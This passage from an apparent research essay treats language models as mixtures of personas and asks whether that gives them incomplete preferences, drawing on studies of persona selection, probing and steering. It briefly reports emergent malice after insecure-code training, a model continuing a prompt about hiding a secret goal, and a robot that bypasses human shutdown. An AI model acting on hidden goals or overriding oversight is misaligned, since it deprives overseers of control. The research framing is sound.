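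Wentworth objected in a reply to Petersen that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the start. Once it picks a plan, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but at the start it could have gone either way.

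If a mule started over many times and chose a new plan each time, it would sometimes go to the hay and sometimes to the water. If a deal had settled the matter permanently, it would go the same way every time. Researchers can make this comparison with a language model because it starts many conversations from the same state. If training had completed the model's preferences, the variation between runs should largely disappear.

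### Forced choices that look like noise

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person with two utility functions who must choose between options she can't compare. They assume she adds the two functions with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, but can't use exactly the same weight every time, so a new *w* is drawn for each choice from a distribution with mean *t*. If the first utility function favors *x* over *y* by *d*₁ and the second favors it by *d*₂, she chooses *x* whenever *wd*₁ + (1 − *w*)*d*₂ is positive.

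If *w* varies only a little, the probability that she chooses *x* is approximately

Φ( (*td*₁ + (1 − *t*)*d*₂) / (*τ*|*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ),

where *τ* is the standard deviation of *w*, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A common model of a person who makes random errors has the same form, with a single utility difference on top and a constant amount of noise underneath. To an observer who assumes that she has one utility function, a perfectly consistent person with two therefore looks like someone who makes mistakes.

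The apparent noise depends on how much her utility functions disagree. Suppose she takes a weighted average of the Carer's and the Scholar's ratings, and the Carer's weight varies with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The Carer favors A over B by 1 point and the Scholar favors B by 2, so the average difference is 0.2 in favor of B. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and she chooses A about 25 percent of the time. If both had favored B by 0.2, the average difference would be the same, but she would choose B every time.

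Mixing the ratings is different from drawing a whole persona for each choice. If she followed the Carer in 60 percent of her choices and the Scholar in the rest, she would choose A over B 60 percent of the time, no matter how much stronger the Scholar's feelings were. When she mixes the ratings, the strength of those feelings affects how often she chooses A. Drawing a persona is the extreme case in which the weight is always 0 or 1, and the approximate formula does not apply to it.

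Benavoli and colleagues consider what a machine would learn from such choices. In their model, a robot designed to satisfy a person's preferences can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her and let her switch it off. If she chooses without errors and the robot is uncertain about what she wants, deferring is always optimal. If she seems to make errors and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never optimal, because she might overrule it by mistake. Forcing her to choose between incomparable options can make her seem to make errors, which can lead an overconfident robot to bypass her. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and point out that the human comparisons used to train language models usually don't allow this.

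Their result shows that incomplete preferences can produce choices that look noisy, but other causes can too. For example, a person with one utility function may struggle to tell similar options apart. In the standard model of such errors, the noise is the same for every pair of options, while in their model it grows with the conflict between the utility functions. Tests on choice probabilities might detect this difference.

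## Language models as mixtures of personas

The Carer, the Scholar and the Trader are invented, but there is reason to expect characters like them in a language model. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token in text by millions of people. A model that can work out what kind of person is writing predicts the text better, so training rewards this ability even though nobody labels the text with its author's beliefs or values.

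### Why prediction rewards knowing the speaker

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a text that is about to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe they are, but to predict the next words well, a model has to estimate what else a person with this belief would think.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels identifying the authors.

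Suppose that the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap. If an article opens with an A statement, its author can't be B-type. An O-type author would open that way only half the time, so the author is twice as likely to be A-type as O-type. After five A statements in a row, the odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type are 32 to 1, and the next statement is almost certain to be an A statement. A network that kept assigning equal probability to A and B statements would therefore predict most articles badly.

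The trained network learned this structure. When Andreas sampled new articles from it, 31 percent fit an A-type author, 33 percent fit a B-type author, and 36 percent fit only an O-type author. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

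Andreas describes a similar result with real text, from a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its units came to track whether a review was favorable and predicted high or low ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write glowing or scathing reviews.

Since articles from the encyclopedia network contradict one another, Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs. Only the authors it imitates have them, and when the network starts an article, it is not yet set on imitating any particular author.

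### Simulators and their characters

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling a language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. On this view, the model resembles the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike but have no goals.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted these terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who settles on a character as the scene unfolds, rather than one who has studied a role in advance. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with what the model has written so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

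Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start. They note that it could commit to one by writing it down in a hidden monologue. A model that reasons privately before answering may therefore behave differently.

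Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that only its characters can appear to have them. If they are right, any preferences a researcher attributes to a base model must be those of one character or a combination of the preferences of many.

### The mixture formula

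Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this idea as a formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next utterance, and *z* the state of the speaker, including personality, beliefs, emotions and goals. The probability that a person would say *u* is then

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) *dz*.

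The first factor inside the integral is the probability that a speaker in state *z* would say *u*. The second is the probability, given the conversation, that the speaker is in that state. The formula averages the first over all possible states, weighted by the second. Training a model to predict text brings its distribution closer to that of human writing. With representative data and ideal training, the two distributions would match, and the model would be a mixture of the people who wrote the text. Kang and colleagues therefore call base models persona mixture models.

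With three personas, the integral becomes a sum of three terms. Suppose the Carer, the Scholar and the Trader start with equal weights, and the prompt contains the sentence "I never pay the asking price." If the Trader would write this with probability 6 percent and the others with probability 1 percent each, the Trader's weight rises to 6/8. The model then has to choose between A and B, and each persona always picks the option it rates higher.

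| What the model has seen | Carer | Scholar | Trader | Chance of picking A over B | Chance of picking B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The sentence about prices | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| The sentence, then its own choice of A over B | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 1 | 1/7 |
| The sentence, then its own choice of B over A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show how two fresh runs with the same prompt can end up with different speakers. In seven runs out of eight, the model picks A, which leaves the Carer and the Trader as possible speakers. In the other, it picks B and will answer as the Scholar from then on, since only the Scholar rates B above A.

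The chance that the model picks A over B and then C over B is 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4, which is the Trader's weight before the first choice. The whole conversation has the same probability as if the model had drawn one persona at the start and kept it, although the model never has to do this. This depends on its earlier answers staying in its context. If a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, the weights return to those in the second row every time, and the answers can come from different personas.

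Short descriptions allow the same kind of divergence. If a prompt describes the speaker only as a 40-year-old nurse, one run may mention her children and another may say she has none. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because both women fit the description. They recommend adding each new detail to the prompt, or starting with a long life story, so that later answers come from approximately one person.

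But describing personas in more detail can make them less distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with progressively more attributes and measured the distances between the models' internal states for different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between two personas fell from 14.38 when the prompt gave only age and gender to 5.90 for the richest descriptions. The models also reproduced disagreements between real demographic groups poorly. They were instruction-tuned models rather than base models, so the results may partly reflect their later training.

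The law of total probability lets us write any distribution as an average over some hidden variable, much as every preorder can be represented by pass-fail functions. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a model contains personas. The substantive claim is that *z* corresponds to something like a person, so that a single value of *z* shapes the tone, beliefs and choices throughout a text. Andreas's experiment supports this claim in a very simple case where each article had one author.

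Beliefs may also vary less than the formula allows. Kang and colleagues report that models have trouble setting aside their knowledge when they play someone less educated. A model's characters might therefore want different things but share most of their factual beliefs.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers turn base models into the helpful chatbots most people use through post-training, which is further training on instructions, conversations and feedback. Kang and colleagues argue that virtually all post-training moves a model away from a mixture of human speakers. In the formula, the part of *z* that describes personality then depends very little on the context. A remark about never paying the asking price would do little to make the model respond as the Trader.

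To test this, they compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model had to write a human participant's next turn in conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets of conversations with a practical task, such as planning a trip. The models wrote eight continuations for each conversation. The base models continued the transcript, while the post-trained models were instructed to play the human user.

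The table shows results on Reddit for the larger pairs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower numbers mean better predictions. MAUVE scores from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. The last column estimates how many of the eight continuations were effectively different in meaning.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | MAUVE | Distinct continuations out of 8 |
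|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

A perfect model of human writing would have about the same perplexity on human text as on its own. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to this, although all three in the table predict human comments noticeably better than their own. The post-trained Qwen models are much further from it, with low perplexity on their own text and far higher perplexity on human text.

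In one trip-planning conversation, the user had a private list of ten preferences, and the other participant opened by asking how they were doing. The human user and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model added that it wanted places that were safe during the COVID pandemic and had outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 of their assigned preferences per turn, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

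The pattern has exceptions. On one of the task-based collections, the post-trained versions of both Qwen2.5 models had slightly higher MAUVE scores than the base versions and better reproduced the order in which people make requests and give information. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the AI chats. No base model scored above 0.65 on the trip-planning conversations.

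These experiments measure how models write, and a consistent style does not imply consistent preferences, or the reverse. For example, a model with a uniform voice could still answer a moral question differently from one run to the next. The results make it plausible that post-training also narrows the range of preferences, but Kang and colleagues did not ask the models to rank anything.

### The persona selection model

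In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Post-training may then select one of these characters, rather than mix them, and refine its personality, preferences and goals. They call this character the Assistant, and on their account a person who talks to a chatbot is mostly talking to it.

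In a strong version of the idea, post-training updates the weights in the mixture formula. Every training example is evidence about the speaker, and it raises the weight of characters who would have given that response. This helps explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more probable in general. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, the same code is weak evidence about the writer's character, and the broader change does not occur.

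Some behavior of post-trained assistants also seems to come from characters in the training text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training would have rewarded that goal.

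They also cite studies of models' internal workings. In one study, a model became malicious after narrow training, and the internal feature that most strongly controlled the malice also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and this direction already existed in the base models.

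Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulation with no goals beyond those of its characters. One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, even though the user was speaking, not the Assistant. Across 50 variants, the model consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes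 about equal chances.

This may mean that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other speakers it simulates. Marks and colleagues do not regard the experiment as decisive. Other studies have found that a small share of internal features exist only after post-training, which also suggests that post-training does more than select from existing characters.

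On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses which persona responds. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up, and neither character would be lying. A model could handle preferences the same way, for example by answering as the Carer about health and as the Trader about money. Its answers would then come from several rankings without any randomness, and the personas' weights would depend on the options in the question.

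Both accounts imply that a post-trained model is less of a mixture than its base model, but they allow that it may still be a narrower mixture. Training examples may not fully determine the Assistant's character, for instance on moral questions they don't cover. Outside the chat format, post-trained models still behave much like base models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without any of the markers of a conversation, and it treated the request as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

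### Different utilities on a shared internal scale

A post-trained model has a default character but can play others on request. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured whether these characters have different preferences. They repeatedly showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks and had it choose one to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which ranged from math problems to harmful requests. They did this for the default Assistant, with no persona prompt, and for each of six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it is conscious, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty.

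The utilities differed widely, and even the most similar pair, the mathematician and the strategist, had a correlation of only 0.51. The correlation between the evil persona and the Assistant was −0.146, so their preferences were closer to unrelated than to opposite. If both sets of utilities roughly follow a bell curve, this correlation implies that the two rank about 45 percent of task pairs the same way.

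Gilg and colleagues then looked for these utilities inside the model. As a model processes a task, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *x*. They searched for a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, such that

*w* · *x* + *b*

comes as close as possible to the task's utility. Using the Assistant's choices alone, they found weights whose predictions for new tasks had a correlation of about 0.87 with the Assistant's actual utilities.

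The same weights also helped predict the other personas' utilities. When applied to the model's internal states while it played the evil persona, they predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. If they had captured only the Assistant's preferences, the correlation should have been close to −0.146. For every pair of personas, weights fitted to one predicted the other better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would suggest.

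Gilg and colleagues could also use the weights to change the model's choices. They added a multiple of *w* to the model's internal state while it read one task and subtracted it while it read the other. Across the six prompted personas, the chance of choosing a given task rose from about 5 percent when they subtracted on that task to about 95 percent when they added. They could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that *w* only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

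A shared direction is compatible with separate utility functions, because *x* depends on the persona as well as the task. The Carer and the Trader could give an option different scores along the same direction, and the model could then choose by reading that direction. Gilg and colleagues found a sign of this when they inserted prewritten responses to matched harmful and harmless requests into the model's side of the conversation. The same weights gave the harmless versions higher scores under the Assistant and the harmful versions higher scores under the evil persona.

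The sharing is far from complete. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When Gilg and colleagues applied weights from one prompted persona to another, the predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona that supplied the weights, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona they were meant to predict. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the same method of steering had no comparable effect. When they trained that model to be a sadist instead of prompting it, weights fitted to the Assistant were almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and weights fitted to the sadist were almost useless for predicting the Assistant's. But weights from a smaller Llama model did transfer to versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, so training a persona into a model does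 not always prevent sharing.

They also checked whether something like the Assistant underlies every persona. If it did, predictions for one persona based on another should lean toward the Assistant more than toward other personas. The predictions leaned slightly more toward the mathematician than toward the Assistant, and about as much toward Aura and the strategist.

One model can therefore make choices that fit several quite different utility functions, at least when prompts tell it which persona to play. Without such prompts, it may use only one of them. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the default utilities (the correlation was 0.975), and the experiment doesn't show how often an unprompted model would act like the slacker or the strategist. The method also assigns each task a single number for each persona, so it assumes that each persona has a complete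 ranking and treats any inconsistency in its choices as noise.

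## The argument from many personas to incomplete preferences

A language model can play characters with different preferences, and a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking. Together, these two facts suggest the following argument:

1. In the contexts that researchers study, a model's answers are a mixture over personas.
2. Each persona has complete, transitive preferences.
3. The model's own preference is whatever all its personas agree on.
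4. Therefore, if two personas rank some pair of options in opposite ways, the model has incomplete preferences, and the personas' utility functions are a multi-utility representation of them.

The argument is valid. If the Carer ranks A above B and the Scholar ranks B above A, then by premise 3 the model ranks neither option at least as high as the other. All three premises are open to doubt, and premise 3 is the weakest.

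### One persona or many?

Premise 1 may be true of a base model but false of the chatbot developers make from it, because post-training may leave a single character. Whether it does may also depend on the subject. Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. They needed the equivalent of about three equally weighted rankings to describe the same model's choices about which of two jokes was funnier.

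Several rankings do not have to come from several personas. Four of the seven models in that study also needed more than one ranking when they compared the half-lives of isotopes, which is a factual question that does not depend on values. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items.

The mixture can also change from one question to the next, for example if questions about health bring out the Carer and questions about money bring out the Trader. The answers would then come from personas, but not from one fixed mixture of them. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fit a fixed mixture of complete, transitive rankings. In the other 47 sets, either the weights shifted between questions, or the personas made errors, or the choices did not come from personas with such rankings.

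If premise 1 fails because the Assistant is the only persona left, the model may still have incomplete preferences, since its training may not have determined how the Assistant ranks every pair of options. The conclusion would then be true, but not because personas disagree.

### Personas who cannot decide

The people whose writing trains a model often have incomplete preferences. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for such different reasons that she cannot always rank a collection with more marbles against one with more matchsticks. Edi Karni cites three experimental studies that found incomplete preferences in real people, by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, by Sautua, and by Cettolin and Riedl. A model that imitates such people well should also imitate their indecision, which contradicts premise 2.

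A weaker premise is enough for the conclusion, namely that each persona's preferences are reflexive and transitive. Each persona then has its own set of utility functions, and we can pool these sets. A persona ranks *x* at least as high as *y* exactly when every function in its set does, so all the personas do exactly when every function in the pool does. The pool therefore represents what the personas agree on. (For lotteries, each persona's preferences must also satisfy independence and continuity.)

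After this change, the functions no longer correspond one to one with the personas. Mira's set might contain one function that favors marbles and another that favors matchsticks. Neither function describes a character the model plays, because the only character here is Mira, who loves both.

The weaker premise also makes the argument harder to test. A complete ranking without ties determines what a persona will choose, but an incomplete one does not. Suppose a persona cannot rank A, B and C and has to choose between them in pairs. It could pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time without going against any of its preferences. A model that played only this persona would produce that cycle every time, which no mixture of complete rankings without ties can do.

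Transitivity is harder to give up. Suppose every persona ranks A above B and B above C, and all but one rank A above C. The exception has cyclic preferences and ranks C above A. The personas then disagree about A and C, so their shared preferences are not transitive and have no multi-utility representation.

A persona can plausibly be muddled. Marks and colleagues report an exchange in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself in the next line. They suspect that the network was portraying a character who is knowledgeable but also says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and they compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. A character who contradicts itself about arithmetic may also lack a consistent ranking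 of options.

### Sampling without agreement

Premise 3 does not follow from the other two. As Kang and colleagues explain, one can generate a reply from a persona mixture by drawing a speaker and then drawing something that speaker would say. Neither step compares the reply with what the other speakers would have said. If the first draw selects the Scholar, the model picks B over A, even if every other persona prefers A.

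A model that acted only on what its personas agree on would have to work out each persona's answer and, whenever the answers differed, abstain or keep what it already has. Engineers could build such a system. Kang and colleagues have built a "tandem" that resembles it in one respect. A base model proposes several replies, and an instruction-tuned model selects one without rewriting it. But the second model applies its own criteria and does not check whether the personas agree.

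Karni and Safra (2016), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, show how the same set of rankings can support both random choice and incomplete preferences. Their decision maker has a set of possible states of mind, each of which they describe as a "mood, or persona" with its own complete preferences. Chance selects the state of mind, which then determines the choice. If *μ* is the probability distribution over states of mind *ω*, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

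*μ*({*ω* : *u*(*ω*, *x*) ≥ *u*(*ω*, *y*)}),

or the total probability of the states of mind that rank *x* at least as high as *y*, leaving aside how the decision maker breaks ties. Karni and Safra then connect this to theories of incomplete preference, in which a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* only if every state of mind does. When the states of mind disagree, the choice may be random, and *μ* gives its frequency. Unanimity summarizes the set of states, but it plays no part in how the person chooses.

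The same decision maker also has a complete ranking of menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later, once she knows her state of mind. To value a menu, she takes the rating of its best option in each state of mind and averages these ratings. If we treat the three personas as equally likely states of mind and their ratings as comparable, the menu containing only A is worth (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2. The menu containing A and B is worth (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67, because the Scholar would pick B. Her ranking of single-option menus also ranks the options themselves, and here A, B and C tie. If the personas had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, A would come first.

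These averages make sense only if she can compare how well off she would be in different states of mind. Karni and Safra assume that she can say, for example, that she would rather hear Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood than Mozart's Requiem when depressed. They acknowledge that such preferences are hypothetical and that she can express them only in words. Still, the same distribution over personas can support an incomplete ranking, a pattern of random choices and a complete ranking. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat the incomplete ranking as the model's own preference, as Premise 3 does.

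A model could have settled preferences even where its personas disagree. Ok and Tserenjigmid contrast their politician, who tosses a coin between two ideologies whenever he gives an opinion, with one who is a republican on half of the issues and a socialist on the other half. They consider the second politician neither irrational nor random. A model whose persona depended only on the subject would likewise have a definite answer to every question.

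A language model could also pursue something that none of its personas wants. Marks and colleagues imagine that training a chatbot to hold people's attention produces a simple mechanism that searches for whichever persona a user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then steer toward engagement even if no persona had that goal, yet premise 3 implies that the system would have no preference for engagement.

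### The dissenting persona

If a model acted only on what all its personas agreed on, it would probably have very few preferences. Adding a persona can remove comparisons from the unanimity relation but never add any. Karni and Vierø have developed measures of how incomplete a preference relation is, and by any reasonable measure, each new persona leaves the model's preferences at least as incomplete as before.

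The Carer, the Scholar and the Trader agree only that D is worst. A fourth persona, the Contrarian, reverses the Carer's ranking, putting D first, then C, B and A. The Carer and the Contrarian disagree about all six pairs, so the only thing all four personas agree on is that each option is as good as itself.

Models can play characters like this, and the personas that Gilg and colleagues studied included a contrarian and an evil character. If seven personas had unrelated rankings, all seven would agree about a given pair of options one time in 64. Similarities between personas, such as the mathematician and the strategist, would make unanimous agreement more likely, while the evil persona's negative correlation with the Assistant would make it less likely.

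Unanimity can be rare even if no single persona is so perverse. Suppose each persona independently has a 1 percent chance of dissenting from the usual ranking of a pair. The chance that none dissents is 0.99ⁿ for *n* personas, which is about 37 percent for 100 personas and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Real people's opinions are not independent, so the chance would fall more slowly, but the training text comes from millions of authors.

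A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability greater than zero. If we attribute every possible answer to some persona, the personas will never be unanimous on a forced choice. We could instead treat the rarest answers as noise, but then we would need a way to tell a rare persona from a random error.

The personas might still agree on some preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, and the model always changed the subject. This suggests that post-training can establish a few preferences that hold for nearly every character a model would play. But if these were its only preferences, premise 3 would treat a model that chose A over B in 99.9 percent of runs the same as one that chose each option half the time. The conclusion would then be true of almost any model,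 so it would reveal little about a particular one.

### When nearly all personas agree

An obvious repair is to ignore small minorities and say that the model ranks *x* above *y* whenever personas with at least 1 − *ε* of the total weight do, for some small *ε* such as 10 percent. For simplicity, suppose that no persona ranks two options equally.

Suppose that *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each with a share of exactly 1 − *ε*. Personas with a weight of *ε* reject the first comparison, and personas with a weight of *ε* reject the second. If these are different personas, only 1 − 2*ε* of the weight belongs to personas that accept both. Those personas also rank *x* above *z*, since their own rankings are transitive, but nothing guarantees that any others do. With *ε* at 10 percent, the guaranteed share is 80 percent, which is below the threshold. The following mixture has exactly that share:

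| Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 80% | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 10% | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| 10% | *z*, *x*, *y* |

Here 90 percent rank *x* above *y*, and 90 percent rank *y* above *z*, but only 80 percent rank *x* above *z*. With a threshold of 90 percent, the model would prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but not *x* to *z*. No set of utility functions can represent such a relation. For a chain of *k* links, the share guaranteed to rank the first option above the last is only 1 − *kε*, which falls to zero after ten links at 90 percent.

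Any threshold below 100 percent allows cycles if there are enough options. At two thirds, the original three personas with equal weights produce the same cycle as in a majority vote. More generally, take *n* options in a circle and *n* equally weighted personas, each of whom ranks the options by starting at a different point and going around. Only one persona rejects each link, the preference for one option over the next, so every link has a share of (*n* − 1)/*n*. With ten options, that is enough for a cycle at a threshold of 90 percent. A threshold above (*n* − 1)/*n* rules out cycles among *n* options, because every persona must reject at least one link of any cycle. But the mixture of *x*, *y* and *z* shows that such a threshold does not ensure transitivity.

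Adding the missing comparisons to restore transitivity can override a unanimous preference when the threshold is two thirds. Two of the three personas prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A+, the improved version of A. Transitivity would then put A above A+, although all three personas prefer A+.

A better approach is to decide first which personas to ignore and then require unanimity among the rest. This always produces a preorder, but the preorder depends on which personas are ignored. In the table, if we ignore the personas that rank *y* first, the rest agree only that *x* is better than *y*. If we ignore those that rank *z* first, the rest agree only that *y* is better than *z*. The 90 percent threshold fails because it ignores one minority when comparing *x* with *y* and the other when comparing *y* with *z*. A researcher might have grounds for excluding a persona, such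 as evidence that post-training had nearly eliminated it, but how often the model chooses each option in a pair is not sufficient grounds by itself.

Minardi and Savochkin proposed an alternative without a cutoff, grades of indecisiveness, which measure how decisively a person favors one option over another. Karni and Safra show that the probability of the states of mind that favor the option can serve as this measure. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, since, as Ok and Tserenjigmid note about their own cutoff, there is no a priori reason to pick a particular value. However, a claim of incompleteness requires dividing pairs into those the model ranks and those it cannot rank, and the grades, which are the same numbers as the choice probabilities, do not do this.

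### Whose preferences are they?

Premise 3 refers to "the model's own preference", which could mean the preference of the network, of an individual persona or of the Assistant.

If the network is only a neutral simulator, it has no preferences of its own, complete or incomplete. If it has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, those goals may be unrelated to what its characters agree on. Neither view supports premise 3.

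If it is individual personas that have preferences, then by premise 2 those preferences are complete, and nothing has the incomplete ones. Gilg and colleagues suggest that things can go well or badly for a being, in a way that matters morally, only if it has broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are therefore more likely than models to be such beings.

Personas in a population may disagree with one another even if none of them is undecided. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that economists working in discrete choice theory interpret choice probabilities as the behavior of a group of people who each choose predictably. If 60 percent of a city's commuters take the train and the rest drive, every commuter may still be able to rank the two. Ok and Tserenjigmid instead study the choices of a single individual, but the probabilities alone do not determine which interpretation is right.

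The Assistant is the most promising candidate. Suppose that several versions of its character fit the training examples equally well and differ only on questions the examples do not cover. It is then natural to say that training has settled only the preferences all the versions share. This gives a clear reason to require unanimity, and villains and contrarians cannot prevent it because they are not versions of the Assistant.

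But this does not quite show that the Assistant has incomplete preferences. If every version has a complete ranking, training has settled that the Assistant has a complete ranking, although not which one. Similarly, if a novel never specifies whether its detective prefers tea to coffee, readers would not conclude that she is unable to rank them. The unanimity relation would describe what training has settled about the Assistant's preferences, so a gap in it would mean that training left the Assistant's ranking of two options unspecified, not that the Assistant cannot compare them.

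### Descriptive and mechanistic readings

A defender of the argument could reply that a multi-utility representation only describes an agent's preferences, and that its utility functions need not correspond to real parts of the agent. Economists use utility functions to describe shoppers without assuming that shoppers calculate utilities. Likewise, one can describe an agent as a committee without believing that the agent has members.

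This descriptive reading is legitimate, but it reverses the argument by starting from preferences that already have gaps and finding utility functions to fit them. For options without risk, such functions exist for every preorder, whether or not the agent contains personas. Inferring the gaps from the personas requires a claim about how the personas produce the model's preferences. Premise 3 looks like such a claim, but no known mechanism in language models supports it.

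The two readings also support different predictions. A committee whose members have vetoes can miss a series of trades that would benefit them all. An agent may have the same gaps in its preferences because it lacks the information or time to compare its options. We can describe that agent as the same committee, but it won't necessarily miss the same trades, since it has no members to block them.

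In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that such ambiguity is very common. She describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then sees Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and now leans toward the Xi'an noodles. It seems irrational for a dish she won't order to change her choice between the other two. On one account, from Howes and colleagues, she has stable preferences but can access them only through noisy samples, and seeing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat another dish is evidence that she likes them a lot. A second account, which Aronowitz adapts from the work of Thomas Icard, uses the same mathematics but takes the diner's preferences to be her dispositions to produce the noisy samples, with no stable preferences behind them.

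The two accounts predict the same orders at the restaurant but differ on what the diner's preferences are. Aronowitz uses Icard's example of a Galton box to answer the worry that the second account leaves out where the samples come from. In a Galton box, balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is in effect a sample from that distribution, although the box contains no record of the curve.

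Like the box, a language model whose answers vary might tend to answer in certain proportions without storing several rankings, or even a single ranking obscured by noise. According to Aronowitz, almost every theory of how agents approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts.

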